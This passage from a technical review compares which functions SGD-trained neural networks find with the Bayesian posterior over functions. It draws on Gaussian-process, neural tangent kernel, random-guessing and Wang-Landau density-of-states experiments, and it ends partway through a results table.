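With squared loss and a million samples from each, SGD misclassified 1.88 percent of the test images on average and the Gaussian process 1.61 percent. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70 percent of SGD's probability and 99.96 percent of the Gaussian process's. The same few tens of functions made up 90 percent of the probability in each sample. For the functions compared, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten, which is a close match given that the average probability of a function that fits the training data is about 10^-30.

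According to Mingard's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, the most likely function in both lists was the same one, which made a single error and had about half of the probability in each. Test accuracy alone could not have revealed that SGD and the random network most often made the same mistake.

The match isn't exact. About 23,000 of the million training runs ended at functions outside the shared set, compared with about 400 of the million posterior draws. Mingard notes in the thesis that the functions SGD rarely found all had even lower probability under the posterior, so the two distributions can't be equal. SGD put more of its probability on unlikely functions, which tend to have more errors. This is consistent with its slightly higher average error.

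It would also be a mistake to count the 913 functions as 913 separate confirmations. Mingard and colleagues found that a few difficult images caused most of the errors, and that errors on different images were nearly independent. If p_i is the chance of getting image i wrong, the probability of a function is then roughly a product over the test images:

$$P(f) \approx \prod_{i\ \text{wrong}} p_i \prod_{i\ \text{right}} (1 - p_i) .$$

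Ten difficult images can generate 2^10 = 1,024 functions. If SGD and the Gaussian process have similar error rates on those ten images, the probabilities of all 1,024 functions will also roughly match. The number of independent tests is therefore closer to the number of difficult images than to 913. Mingard and colleagues themselves say that the agreement on error-prone images helps explain the rest.

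SGD and the Gaussian process might also agree because some digits are so badly written that any good classifier would struggle with them, in which case volume would have little to do with the agreement. A third method in the same experiment makes this explanation less likely.

### The neural tangent kernel as a comparison

The neural tangent kernel describes how gradient descent behaves in very wide networks. For two inputs x and x′, it is

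$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x') ,$$

where f_θ(x) is the network's output before thresholding and the gradients are taken with respect to the weights. The kernel measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output at x. In an ordinary network it changes during training. In a suitable infinite-width limit with infinitely small steps, it stays fixed, and training becomes a linear problem with an exact solution. Since the starting weights are random, the limit gives a distribution over final functions, which one can sample and compare with the other two.

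The kernel method's average error was 1.69 percent, between those of the Gaussian process and SGD. But Mingard and colleagues found that 10 million samples from the kernel method missed functions that accounted for 34.2 percent of SGD's probability and 22.5 percent of the posterior's. SGD found each of two low-error functions in roughly 5 percent of runs, while each had a probability of about 10^-5 or less under the kernel method. The kernel method concentrated heavily on one function with two errors.

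Three methods with nearly the same accuracy on the same images gave noticeably different distributions over functions, so accuracy alone does not explain the match between SGD and the posterior. The posterior was also closer to SGD than the kernel was, which is strange because the kernel is a theory of gradient descent and the posterior involves no gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues suspected that the kernel's infinitely small steps were the reason, but they had not confirmed it.

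### Functions that training never reached

Sampling can only compare functions that appear in a sample. To examine the rest of the posterior, Mingard and colleagues started from the correct test labels, flipped a chosen number of them at random, and used expectation propagation to estimate the probability of the resulting function. They did this for 20 functions at each error rate from 0 to 100 percent. The log probability fell almost linearly as the number of errors rose. Functions with more errors also tended to have a higher critical sample ratio, the complexity measure based on how many inputs lie near a boundary between classes.

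As a check, they multiplied the average probability at each error rate by the number of functions with that error rate and summed the results. The total should be 1 but came to about 0.1, which is not bad for numbers that span so many orders of magnitude.

No comparable estimates exist for SGD. A million training runs cannot measure a probability much below one in a million, so the observed agreement covers roughly the top six orders of magnitude. The average fitting function lies about 24 orders of magnitude further down. If SGD reached some very bad function once in a billion runs, even though that function's posterior probability was 10^-40, the data would look the same. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which functions training usually finds, but it doesn't measure the probabilities of rare ones. Mingard and colleagues say they can only conjecture that SGD's probabilities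 keep falling as the posterior probabilities do.

### Clothes, film reviews and radar signals

The same group repeated the comparison on three other data sets. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes and accessories, which they divided into two groups of five classes. They trained three networks with Adam and cross-entropy: the fully connected network from the MNIST experiment, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, and a convolutional network with max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch. Their average errors were 2.11, 2.25 and 1.96 percent. For all three networks, the probabilities from training correlated strongly with those from the posterior.

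Adding pooling to the architecture made the most probable one-error function more likely in the posterior, and Adam also found that function more often. This is what one would expect if the network's structure were responsible for both.

With squared loss, the pooling network and its Gaussian process both produced the same single function more than 99 percent of the time. This result gives almost no evidence about how well the two match on less likely functions.

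The IMDb data set consists of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. Mingard and colleagues used an LSTM for it, a network that reads a text one word at a time and updates a memory as it goes. The Ionosphere data set is much smaller, with 34 measurements per example and only 301 training examples, and they used a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 256 units. Both test sets had 50 examples. The table below gives the results for squared loss, where they could sample the posterior directly. Its last two columns give the share of each distribution that falls on functions found by both methods.

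| Data | Optimiser | Mean error, optimiser | Mean error, Gaussian process | Shared functions, optimiser | Shared functions, posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.70% | 99.96% |
| IMDb | Adadelta | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Ionosphere | Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |

The overlap is much smaller on the last two data sets. On IMDb this is partly because the samples were small. Training an LSTM is slow, so the comparison used only 2,200 runs and 26,000 posterior draws. When many functions are rare, many of those in one small sample will be absent from the other, even if both samples come from the same distribution.

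On Ionosphere, Adam nearly always ended at functions that the Gaussian process also found, but more than half of the posterior lay on functions that Adam never reached. Limited sampling may explain some of this difference. If the results are taken at face value, Adam's distribution was narrower than the posterior and had a lower average error, so the optimiser seems to have added a helpful bias of its own.

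The cross-entropy results on these two data sets are harder to interpret because the corrections were so large. Mingard and colleagues had to multiply the probabilities from expectation propagation by 97 for Ionosphere and by 115,000 for IMDb. The correction also assumes that the functions the optimiser finds carry nearly all of the posterior, but in the squared-loss samples their share was only about half. The corrected values may therefore be too high by a factor of about two, which is small compared with the factor of 115,000. They still show a correlation, which is some evidence that the ranking is right.

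### Optimiser, batch size and amount of data

The posterior does not depend on the training method, so if training sampled functions exactly in proportion to their prior volume, changing the optimiser or the batch size would not change the results. Mingard and colleagues tested this on MNIST with cross-entropy loss.

| Optimiser | Batch size | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20% |
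| Adam | 512 | 2.67% |
| Adam, learning rate four times as high | 512 | 2.14% |
| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% |

All four optimisers are variants of SGD that adapt their step sizes. For each one, the probability of finding a function correlated well with that function's posterior probability. But the average error varied substantially between optimisers, and the highest was 2.6 times the lowest.

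Errors in expectation propagation can't explain these differences, because the group also compared the optimisers directly with one another. At a batch size of 128, Adam and Adagrad had very similar distributions over functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed. Adam with batches of 32 closely resembled RMSprop with batches of 128. With squared loss, the effect of batch size was reversed, and larger batches gave lower errors. These results give no simple rule for which settings bring training closer to the posterior.

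Training for longer may help. When training continued for 64 passes through the data after the first perfect fit, the average error fell from 2.20 to 1.73 percent for Adam and from 2.63 to 2.19 percent for Adagrad, and the scatter around the posterior shrank.

In his thesis, Mingard also studied the effect of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. From SGD's distribution over functions on MNIST, he inferred an "effective prior", the prior that would produce that distribution when conditioned on the training data. At a very low learning rate of 10^-5, the effective prior ranked functions in much the same order as the true prior, and probability again fell in inverse proportion to rank. Higher learning rates could make this drop steeper, giving the top few functions a larger share.

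Every setting in the table has an error below 3 percent, whereas random guessing would give 50 percent, so the differences between settings are small by comparison. Mingard and colleagues argue that volume explains why networks generalise at all, while the optimiser and its settings account for the smaller differences between well-trained networks. Their MNIST results support this division. But a factor of 2.6 in the error rate matters when choosing a training method, and it shows that the posterior only approximately predicts which functions training finds.

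The amount of training data had a clearer effect. With Adam, cross-entropy and batches of 128, the average error fell from 6.65 percent with 1,000 training images to 0.89 percent with 20,000, and the correlation with the posterior became much tighter. With only 1,000 images, squared loss and Adagrad, the functions that the Gaussian process found accounted for only about 40 percent of the optimiser's probability. The match seems best when the data leave only a few plausible functions.

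### What happens when a fifth of the labels are random

SGD and the Gaussian process disagreed most clearly when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20 percent of the MNIST training labels, using squared loss and a test set of 50 images. The randomised labels raised SGD's average error on these images from 2.64 to 13.4 percent, but raised the Gaussian process's only from 3.22 to 5.80 percent. The functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3 percent of the posterior probability but only 24.3 percent of SGD's probability.

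Small samples can't explain this. Nearly all the draws from the posterior fell on the shared functions, so if SGD had followed the same distribution, nearly all its runs would have ended there too, but about three quarters ended on other functions. SGD found the functions with large volume, but it also found many with small volume.

Mingard and colleagues attribute the failure to a weaker bias in the posterior. When they added noise to the labels, the probability of a function fell less steeply as its number of test errors rose. Their argument for why SGD should follow volume is only heuristic, and it relies on differences in volume being large enough to outweigh everything else that affects which function training reaches.

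An invented example shows why the strength of the bias matters. Suppose there are 50 equally difficult test images and SGD triples the odds of getting each one wrong. If the posterior odds of an error are 1 to 1,000 on each image, the function with no errors has a posterior probability of 95 percent, and SGD finds it in 86 percent of runs. Few people would notice that difference on a plot that covers many orders of magnitude. If the odds are 1 to 20, the same function has a posterior probability of about 9 percent, and SGD finds it in 0.09 percent of runs. The average number of errors is 2.4 under the posterior and 6.5 under SGD. SGD distorts the odds equally in both cases, but its results are close to the posterior only in the first.

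The real experiment gave similar averages, 2.9 errors for the Gaussian process and 6.7 for SGD. But a constant distortion can't be the whole explanation, because SGD made fewer errors than the Gaussian process on the same 50 images before the researchers added noise. Fitting wrong labels also takes more training, so the noise may have changed how SGD behaves as well as weakening the bias.

The failure affects how to interpret the successes. Counting functions is practical only when a few of them are very likely, so the test sets are very small, and Mingard and colleagues chose a way of preparing the IMDb reviews that would make the same functions recur. But a match is also easiest to get under these conditions, because prior volume is most likely to determine which functions SGD finds. The group acknowledges that the optimiser's own bias may be larger on harder problems.

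### Does the infinite-width limit decide the result?

A common objection is that these experiments compare SGD with something that is not really a neural network. The hidden layers of a trained network compute features, which are intermediate quantities such as whether an image contains a loop or a vertical stroke. Training an ordinary network often changes these features to suit the task. In the infinite-width limit that gives the Gaussian process, conditioning on the training data changes the distribution of the last layer's weights, but the hidden layers still look like those of an untrained network. The Gaussian process therefore leaves out feature learning, which may be an important part of how networks generalise.

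Only the posterior used the infinite-width limit. SGD trained finite networks at ordinary learning rates, and their hidden layers were free to change. If learning features had strongly affected which functions SGD found, the two lists would have differed, so assuming infinite width didn't guarantee a match.

It is still unclear whether the Gaussian process gives the right volumes for a finite network. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a network of two hidden layers of 784 units. They drew 10 million random weight settings, recorded the labels that each gave to ten MNIST images, and found that the frequencies agreed extremely well with samples from the Gaussian process. But ten images have only 1,024 possible labellings, and the test involved no training data, so it doesn't show that the approximation stays accurate after conditioning on 10,000 images.

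Mingard and colleagues also ran a test that avoids the infinite-width limit, using the small network with seven binary inputs. They took 32 of the 128 possible inputs as training data and sampled the true posterior of the finite network by guess and check, with 10 billion random weight settings. For all seven target functions they tried, SGD's probabilities correlated with the posterior probabilities and were of a similar size. With cross-entropy loss, SGD found the most likely functions about twice as often as expected from the posterior. A factor of two is small compared with the range of probabilities, but it can noticeably change the average error when one function has most of the probability.

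In the same test, expectation propagation came close to the true probabilities for the simplest targets but did badly on the most complex ones, where sampling from it never produced the same function twice. Even those targets were fairly simple, because the researchers had to choose functions that random networks compute often enough to sample.

These checks show that the match isn't an artefact of the infinite-width limit, at least for very small networks. But the close match may still be specific to wide networks on easy problems. A network with 1,024 units per layer is wide for images of 784 pixels, and telling odd digits from even ones is easy, so the network may be able to fit the data while barely changing its features. Mingard and colleagues also cite 2020 work by Wenzel and colleagues, which used Monte Carlo sampling to approximate the posterior of finite networks. That work found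 larger differences in performance from SGD than studies based on Gaussian processes had.

Mingard has since moved towards the narrower reading. In his thesis, he says that SGD closely approximates Bayesian inference for wide networks on simple tasks, but that the approximation breaks down when networks begin to learn features different from their initial ones.

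## Comparing SGD with networks found by random guessing

Guess and check draws random weights until a network fits the training data. Researchers can use it to compare SGD with the posterior without a Gaussian process. It uses no optimiser that could add a bias.

The first network that fits is an exact sample from the posterior, and *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) treats guess and check and posterior sampling as the same thing. To see why, take a function f that fits the training data. For guess number k to be the first success and to compute f, the k − 1 guesses before it must all fail, which gives a probability of (1 − P(S))^(k−1) P(f). Adding this up over all k gives

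$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (1-P(S))^{k-1}\, P(f) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)} = P_B(f|S) .$$

This holds for a network of any width and architecture, so it avoids the errors that the infinite-width limit and expectation propagation can introduce. But guessing is slow, because finding one network that fits the training set takes 1/P(S) guesses on average. If random networks labelled images as if by coin flip, fitting 16 images would take 2^16 = 65,536 guesses and fitting 32 would take about 4.3 billion. Experimenters therefore use two classes and, usually, a few dozen training images at most.

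These experiments also compare the average test accuracy of the networks that fit, which is a coarser measure than the one Mingard and colleagues used. The comparison with the neural tangent kernel showed that equal averages are weak evidence that two distributions match, but a difference between the averages is much stronger evidence of a mismatch. If SGD's average accuracy is ten percentage points higher than that of guessing, at least 10 percent of SGD's runs would have to end at different functions for the two distributions to match.

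### Guessing on small image tasks

Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), compared guessing with SGD on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with 2 to 32 training images, and guessed each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Their version of LeNet had more than 10,000 weights and could label every training image correctly while getting 10,000 test images wrong. Even so, the guessed networks did much better than linear models, and about as well as SGD-trained networks with a similar loss.

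The condition about loss is important. For two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an image x with label y, either −1 or 1, is

$$\ell = \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y\,g(x)}\big) ,$$

where g(x) is the difference between the network's two outputs. The sign of g(x) determines the label, but the loss keeps falling as a correct g(x) moves further from zero. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights of one layer doubles g(x) without changing any label. Any network that fits the data can therefore reach a loss as close to zero as one likes. To remove this freedom, Chiang and colleagues rescaled the weights of each layer to a fixed norm before calculating the loss. They then sorted the networks into bins by this normalised loss and compared guessing with SGD inside each bin.

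Within each loss bin, networks found by SGD and by random guessing had similar accuracy on both data sets. Networks in the lower-loss bins generalised better, although every network fitted the training images perfectly. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do far better if networks were not grouped by loss, because most guessed networks have high losses.

Comparing SGD with random guessing separately within each bin of normalised loss removes the bias that the experiment is supposed to look for. Suppose that networks with a high normalised loss get 80 percent of test images right and networks with a low one get 95 percent, whichever method finds them. If 90 percent of guessed networks have a high loss and 90 percent of SGD's networks have a low one, the two methods have the same accuracy within each bin, but guessing averages 81.5 percent overall and SGD averages 93.5 percent.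 In this invented case, SGD's whole advantage comes from reaching low-loss networks more often than their volume would predict.

A defender of the volume hypothesis could argue that it was always about low-loss networks, so a guess should count only if its loss is below some threshold. This version is reasonable but weaker, because volume no longer explains why training ends in the low-loss part of the space when most perfect fits lie elsewhere. The explanation would have to involve SGD or some other training method.

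Guessing was too slow for larger training sets or more classes, so Chiang and colleagues used two other methods that need no gradients. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries random points near the best solution so far. Both found networks that generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. They concluded that the tendency to find good solutions is "generic", meaning it doesn't depend strongly on the optimiser, and that generalisation can be explained without a bias of SGD.

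The searches support the claim that gradients are unnecessary, but they provide little evidence about volume, as the group notes. Both methods improve step by step from a starting point, so, like SGD, they can reach some functions more often than the volume of those functions would suggest.

### Why large initial weights stall SGD

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced much of the apparent match to the starting weights. The main task was to tell handwritten 0s from 7s, given eight training images of each. They used each method to collect 2,000 LeNets that fitted all 16 images, and tested them on the 2,008 images of these digits in the MNIST test set. SGD ran for 60 passes through the data, in batches of two, with a fixed learning rate.

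When Peleg and Hein drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD averaged 83.6 percent accuracy on the test images and guessing averaged 82.8 percent. They then switched to Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that gives smaller starting weights to units with more inputs. SGD's average rose to 96.3 percent, but the average for guessing hardly changed. Drawing the weights uniformly between −0.2 and 0.2 also improved SGD considerably.

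Rescaling a ReLU network's weights doesn't change the labels it assigns, at least without constant terms. Random guessing therefore finds the same functions with the same probabilities whether the weights are drawn from between −0.2 and 0.2 or between −1 and 1.

The scale of the weights matters for SGD because it changes the slope of the loss. When an image has the correct label, the slope of the loss with respect to the size of g(x) is −1/(1 + e^|g(x)|). If a network with large weights has just fitted an image with |g(x)| = 20, the slope is about two billionths in size, and training on that image has almost no effect. Dividing every weight by five shrinks |g(x)| by a factor of 5^5 = 3,125, to 0.0064, because LeNet has five layers. The label stays the same, but the size of the slope rises to about a half. The larger network's output is 5^4 = 625 times more sensitive to each weight, but this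 offsets very little of the difference.

Peleg and Hein tracked the gradients during training. With weights between −1 and 1, the gradients became very small as soon as the network fitted the data, so SGD practically stopped. With smaller weights, SGD kept improving the network long after the first fit. The near tie between SGD and guessing therefore came from runs in which SGD had hardly begun to optimise.

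Starting SGD from the same distribution as the guesses, as Chiang and colleagues did, doesn't determine which scale to use, because guessing from the smaller uniform weights gives the same functions. The posterior over functions is therefore the same at both scales, but SGD's average accuracy is very different, so SGD must depart from sampling by volume at one or both scales. At the standard scale, the gap of 13.5 points means that at least 13.5 percent of SGD's runs would have to end at different functions for the distributions to agree.

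Chiang and colleagues said that without the loss bins, SGD would do far better than guessing, but Peleg and Hein, using the same starting weights, found almost no difference without them. Different training settings might explain this. Either way, the evidence that SGD and guessing perform equally well is poor, because SGD ties with guessing only when it has stalled and otherwise does better.

Peleg and Hein also tested whether guessing and properly initialised SGD produce networks with the same test accuracy at equal loss. After one pass through the data, SGD's networks had normalised losses comparable to those of guessed networks but higher test accuracy, both overall and within the same loss bin. This is some evidence against the weaker hypothesis about low-loss networks, since the method affected accuracy even at fixed loss.

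The gap also appeared for 3s against 5s, for two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes (birds against ships and deer against trucks), and for 0s against 7s with 4 or 32 training images.

### Two ways to normalise the loss

Chiang and colleagues also reported that guessed networks generalise better as they get wider, and took this to mean that widening a network increases the share of good solutions. Peleg and Hein argue that this finding depends on how one normalises the loss.

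They wanted the normalised output to reflect the margin, which is the distance from an image to the decision boundary, where the label flips. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of g, meaning the fastest rate at which g can change as the input moves. If z is a point on the boundary, then g(z) = 0 and

$$|g(x)| = |g(x) - g(z)| \le L\,\lVert x - z\rVert .$$

The distance from x to the boundary is at least |g(x)|/L. Rescaling a layer's weights multiplies g and L by the same factor, so this ratio doesn't change. Peleg and Hein used the ratio in the loss instead of g. L is difficult to calculate exactly, so they used the steepest slope of g at any training or test image. This can underestimate L, so the ratio estimates the margin but is no longer a guaranteed minimum.

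Chiang and colleagues in effect divided g by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms instead. A layer's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This works for comparing networks of the same shape, but it can mislead when the widths differ. For example, a layer that passes on 25 signals unchanged has a norm of 5, and one that passes on 100 unchanged has a norm of 10. Neither layer stretches its input, so the wider one doesn't make the function steeper, but it makes the divisor twice as large. A wide network may therefore need a larger true margin than a narrow one to get the same normalised loss.

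Whether accuracy rises or falls with width depends on the divisor used in the loss. When Peleg and Hein compared guessed networks within a fixed bin of the loss used by Chiang and colleagues, they also found that accuracy rises with width, but within a fixed bin of their own loss, it falls. Some bins contain no networks at certain widths, which makes the comparison even harder.

Neither trend is enough to answer the question about volume, because both leave out how many networks fall in each bin. The average accuracy of all the guessed networks barely depends on width. Peleg and Hein base their main conclusions on this average, which needs no normalisation. The advantage of properly initialised SGD doesn't depend on normalisation either.

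### Wider and deeper networks

Peleg and Hein varied the size of the network to separate the effects of the architecture from those of SGD. They attribute an effect of size to the architecture if it appears with both guessing and SGD, and to the optimiser if it appears only with SGD. They tested LeNet, a small ResNet (a convolutional network with residual connections) and a five-layer fully connected network. For each network size and training set size, they used each method to find 100 networks that fit the training data, and averaged the results over four choices of training images.

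| Change | Test accuracy, SGD | Test accuracy, guessing | Probability that a guess fits | Estimated margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider layers | Rises | Mostly constant | Mostly constant | Much larger for SGD, slightly larger for guessing |
| More layers | Constant or falls | Falls | Falls | Smaller for both |

The LeNets used for MNIST had between 269 and 43,746 weights. Even the smallest could fit any labelling of the training images, so every network in the comparison was overparameterised. Widening the networks improved SGD's accuracy on every task, but the accuracy of guessing stayed flat, apart from a slight rise among the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10.

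Making a network 160 times larger changed neither the share of weight space that fits the data nor the average quality of the fits, yet SGD found better ones. This improvement is hard to explain by volume. Peleg and Hein attribute it to SGD's bias towards larger margins, which strengthens with width. A theory of training would need to explain why gradient descent has this bias.

The narrow networks were large enough to represent a good solution. When Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest ones on 400 images, SGD still reached a perfect fit and the networks generalised well. Those weights would also have fitted a subset of those images, but SGD didn't find comparable weights when trained on only the subset. Peleg and Hein ask whether a different optimiser could find them. If so, part of the benefit of large networks would be a side effect of the training method.

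To test the effect of depth, Peleg and Hein started with a LeNet of two convolutional and three fully connected layers and repeatedly removed the largest remaining layer, going from 4,753 weights to 198. Guessing always did worse with more layers. SGD also did worse on the harder tasks, such as telling 3s from 5s, but stayed about the same on 0s against 7s. Because depth affected the two methods in broadly similar ways, Peleg and Hein attribute the worse results to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, and deep networks do very well with enough data.

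Their explanation is that deeper networks compute more complex functions and so overfit. As evidence, they point out that a guess is less likely to fit the data when the network is deep. But a bias towards very simple functions could also make a fit less likely. A network that gives every image the same label can't fit a training set with eight images of each digit, and Mingard, Skalse and colleagues had proved that adding ReLU layers tends to push infinitely wide networks without constant terms towards such functions. The fall in test accuracy is better evidence of overfitting than the fall in the probability of a fit.

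The depth result also mildly supports the idea that volume matters. Adding layers made the typical network found by random guessing worse, and networks trained with SGD either got worse too or did not improve. Mingard and colleagues had seen something similar with pooling, which raised both the posterior probability of a function and the probability that training would find it.

### Starting SGD from a guessed solution

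A network found by random guessing already fits the training data and is typical of the networks that do. Peleg and Hein took 500 such networks and trained them further with SGD. Their average accuracy on the test images rose from 82.5 to 95 percent, and almost every network improved. Afterwards, their accuracies and normalised losses looked the same as those of networks trained with SGD from ordinary random weights.

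The networks started at points that already fit the training data, sampled exactly in proportion to volume, and SGD moved them to points with higher test accuracy. This rules out one simple version of the volume explanation, in which SGD wanders until it reaches a large region of good fits and then stays there.

This test also shows that the result depends on when training stops. Mingard and colleagues normally ended a run at the first perfect fit. Under that rule, these 500 runs would have stopped before the first step, and their functions would have followed the posterior exactly. The bias Peleg and Hein measured in this test therefore comes entirely from training after the first fit. But the stopping rule can't explain everything, because SGD from ordinary starting weights already did better than guessing after one pass through the data.

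In the experiments of Mingard and colleagues, longer training instead brought Adam and Adagrad closer to the posterior. Those experiments used 10,000 training images, and networks drawn from the posterior were already very accurate, so an optimizer could become more accurate while moving closer to the posterior. With 16 images, a typical network that fits them gets about one test image in six wrong, and SGD can improve on that only by moving away from the posterior.

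### How much of the volume hypothesis survives

Peleg and Hein's results refute the claim that SGD and guessing generalise equally well on these tasks, and make it hard to call SGD's bias secondary. Guessing cuts the error rate from the 50 percent expected by chance to 17.2 percent, and SGD cuts it further to 3.7 percent. Most of the improvement in percentage points comes from the architecture, but SGD reduces the remaining error by a factor of 4.6, compared with 2.9 for guessing.

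The architecture still has a large bias of its own. A guessed network that fits only 16 training images correctly labels almost 83 percent of about 2,000 test images. For 0s against 7s, Peleg and Hein also guessed networks that fitted 128 training images. If random networks labelled images by coin flips, finding each one would take about 3.4 × 10^38 guesses, far more than any computer could make. The functions that fit real digits must therefore have far more volume than the average function.

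Every task had two classes, and the main experiments used at most 32 training images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10. Width and depth had the same effects with 128 images of 0s and 7s, but those digits are easy to tell apart and the training set is still tiny. Neither group measured the probability of individual functions, so their results can't show which functions SGD finds more often than their volume would predict, or whether it still ranks functions roughly by volume.

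Peleg and Hein dismiss the close match that Mingard and colleagues found as irrelevant to practical networks because it relied on infinitely wide ones. Their own results suggest that infinite width isn't the main reason for the disagreement. The gap between SGD and guessing grew as they widened the networks, because SGD improved and guessing did not. If infinite width had produced the earlier match, one would expect the gap to shrink.

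The amount of training data is a more likely explanation for the difference. Mingard and colleagues used hundreds of times as many training images, and the match they found weakened when they used fewer. Pakman and colleagues later found that SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows.

Average accuracy also doesn't determine how much of the fitting volume generalises well. Peleg and Hein conclude that good solutions occupy a small part of it, since SGD consistently finds better networks than guessing does. But an average error of 17.2 percent could in principle come from a set in which two thirds of the networks make no errors and the rest are at chance. To decide between such cases, we would need the whole distribution of test accuracy among fitting networks, for training sets much too large to fit by guessing.

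## Measuring how many fitting networks generalise well

Statistical physics has a name for this kind of distribution. The density of states, g(A,Q), is the amount of weight space at each combination of training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. If every weight is either +1 or −1, a network with N weights has 2^N possible settings, and g(A,Q) counts the settings that score A on the training set and Q on the test set. If the weights vary continuously, g(A,Q) is a volume. Among the networks that fit the training data perfectly, the share with test accuracy Q is

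$$\frac{g(A_{\max},Q)}{\sum_{Q'} g(A_{\max},Q')} .$$

With a uniform prior over the weights, the share of fitting networks with test accuracy Q is the sum of the posterior P_B(f|S) over every function f with that accuracy. Measuring this share across all values of Q gives the full distribution of test accuracy, not only the average, but it doesn't identify the individual functions.

Networks have too many weight settings to check one by one. In *Density of states in neural networks*, Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) give the example of a single unit with 100 binary weights, which has about 1.3 × 10^30 settings. Checking one every nanosecond would take more than 10^13 years. They instead estimated the density with a sampling method from physics, but only over training error, so their results don't measure generalisation.

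### The Wang-Landau algorithm

*An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm* (Wang and Landau, 2000) introduced the method for models of magnets. If a random walk through weight space visited each network with probability proportional to 1/g, where g is the density at that network's accuracies, it would spend equal time at every combination of accuracies. The walk would visit a combination with a million networks as often as a combination with one, because each of the million would be a millionth as likely to be visited. Since g is unknown at the start, the algorithm begins with a poor estimate and corrects it whenever the walk visits some combinations too often.

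For a network with binary weights, the steps are these:

1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every combination of A and Q, set a factor f to e ≈ 2.718, and set a visit counter for each combination to zero.
2. Propose a new network by flipping a few randomly chosen weights, and calculate its two accuracies.
3. Accept the new network with probability min(1, g_old/g_new), where g_old and g_new are the current estimates at the old and new accuracies. Otherwise, stay at the old network.
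4. Multiply the estimate at the walk's current combination by f and add one to its counter, whether or not the walk moved.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the counters are nearly flat. A common rule is that no counter may be below 80 percent of the average.
6. Reset the counters, replace f with its square root and return to step 2. Stop when f is very close to 1.

A large f gives a rough estimate quickly, and smaller values refine it. The estimates of g are only relative, because multiplying them all by the same constant doesn't change the acceptance probabilities, but relative values are enough to calculate the share above.

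A toy network with four binary weights shows why the acceptance rule works. Suppose its score is the number of weights equal to +1. One setting scores 0, four score 1, six score 2, four score 3 and one scores 4. Assume the estimates of g equal these counts and each proposal flips one weight. From a setting that scores 1, three of the four possible flips raise the score to 2, and the walk accepts them with probability 4/6, so it moves up with probability 3/4 × 4/6 = 1/2. From a setting that scores 2, two of the four flips lower the score to 1, and the walk always accepts them, so it moves down with probability 1/2. The rates also balance between the other neighbouring scores. The walk therefore spends a fifth of its time at each score, whereas random guessing would find a score of 2 six times as often as a score of 4.

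This lets the method reach regions that random guessing can't. If random networks assigned ten labels by chance, only one in 10^300 would fit 300 images. The walk can reach such a network gradually, changing a few weights at a time, and each visit to a combination makes a return to it less likely. With f at its initial value of e, 691 extra visits multiply an estimate by about 10^300, enough to offset a difference in volume of that size. The running time therefore depends much less on how rare a region is than on how many combinations there are and how easily the walk moves between them.

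Wang and Landau tested the method on a model magnet with two common kinds of state, separated by intermediate states about a billion times less probable. Ordinary sampling gets stuck in one of the two kinds. They instead ran several walks, each confined to its own range of energies, that together covered both kinds and the states between them, and then joined the estimates. On a smaller magnet with a known exact answer, their estimate of ln g had an average error of 0.035 percent. Nobody can compute the exact answer for a neural network of useful size, so researchers rely on indirect checks, such as whether independent walks agree.

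### Typical networks that beat trained ones

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied the algorithm to points on two interlocking spirals. A small ReLU network had to tell which spiral each point belonged to, given 40 training points. Zhang estimated the density over training loss L and test accuracy Q, and calculated the average test accuracy at each loss:

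$$\langle Q \rangle_L = \frac{\int_0^1 Q\, g(L,Q)\, dQ}{\int_0^1 g(L,Q)\, dQ} .$$

A typical network with loss L is one drawn at random from all networks with that loss. Across eight combinations of network size and training time, typical networks got between 83 and 87 percent of test points right. Networks trained with Adam to the same loss got between 71 and 78 percent.

*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in April 2026) extended the comparison to larger networks and more realistic data. Physicists call the logarithm of g the entropy, so a "high-entropy advantage" means that typical networks generalise better than trained ones.

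For the larger networks, the group treated each weight c_i as the position of an atom and replaced the random flips with simulated motion:

$$\frac{d^2 c_i}{dt^2} = -\frac{\partial \ln g(L,Q)}{\partial c_i} .$$

The force pushes the weights towards losses and accuracies with a lower estimated volume, much as the acceptance rule favours them. Random kicks keep the weights moving. Each step moves all the weights at once, which saves a great deal of time. Computing the force requires a derivative, so the group used a smooth approximation to test accuracy.

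They then compared typical networks with the average of many SGD runs at the same training loss. The main tests used the spirals, house prices, handwritten digits and the electronic band gaps of polymers, and an additional test used CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Task | Training examples | Weights | Typical networks compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirals | 40 | 116 in the smallest network | Much better |
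| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Better |
| Handwritten digits | 250 | 362 | Generally better, especially at low loss |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 43,604 | Much better |
| Polymers | About 450 | 38,501 | Slightly better or equal |

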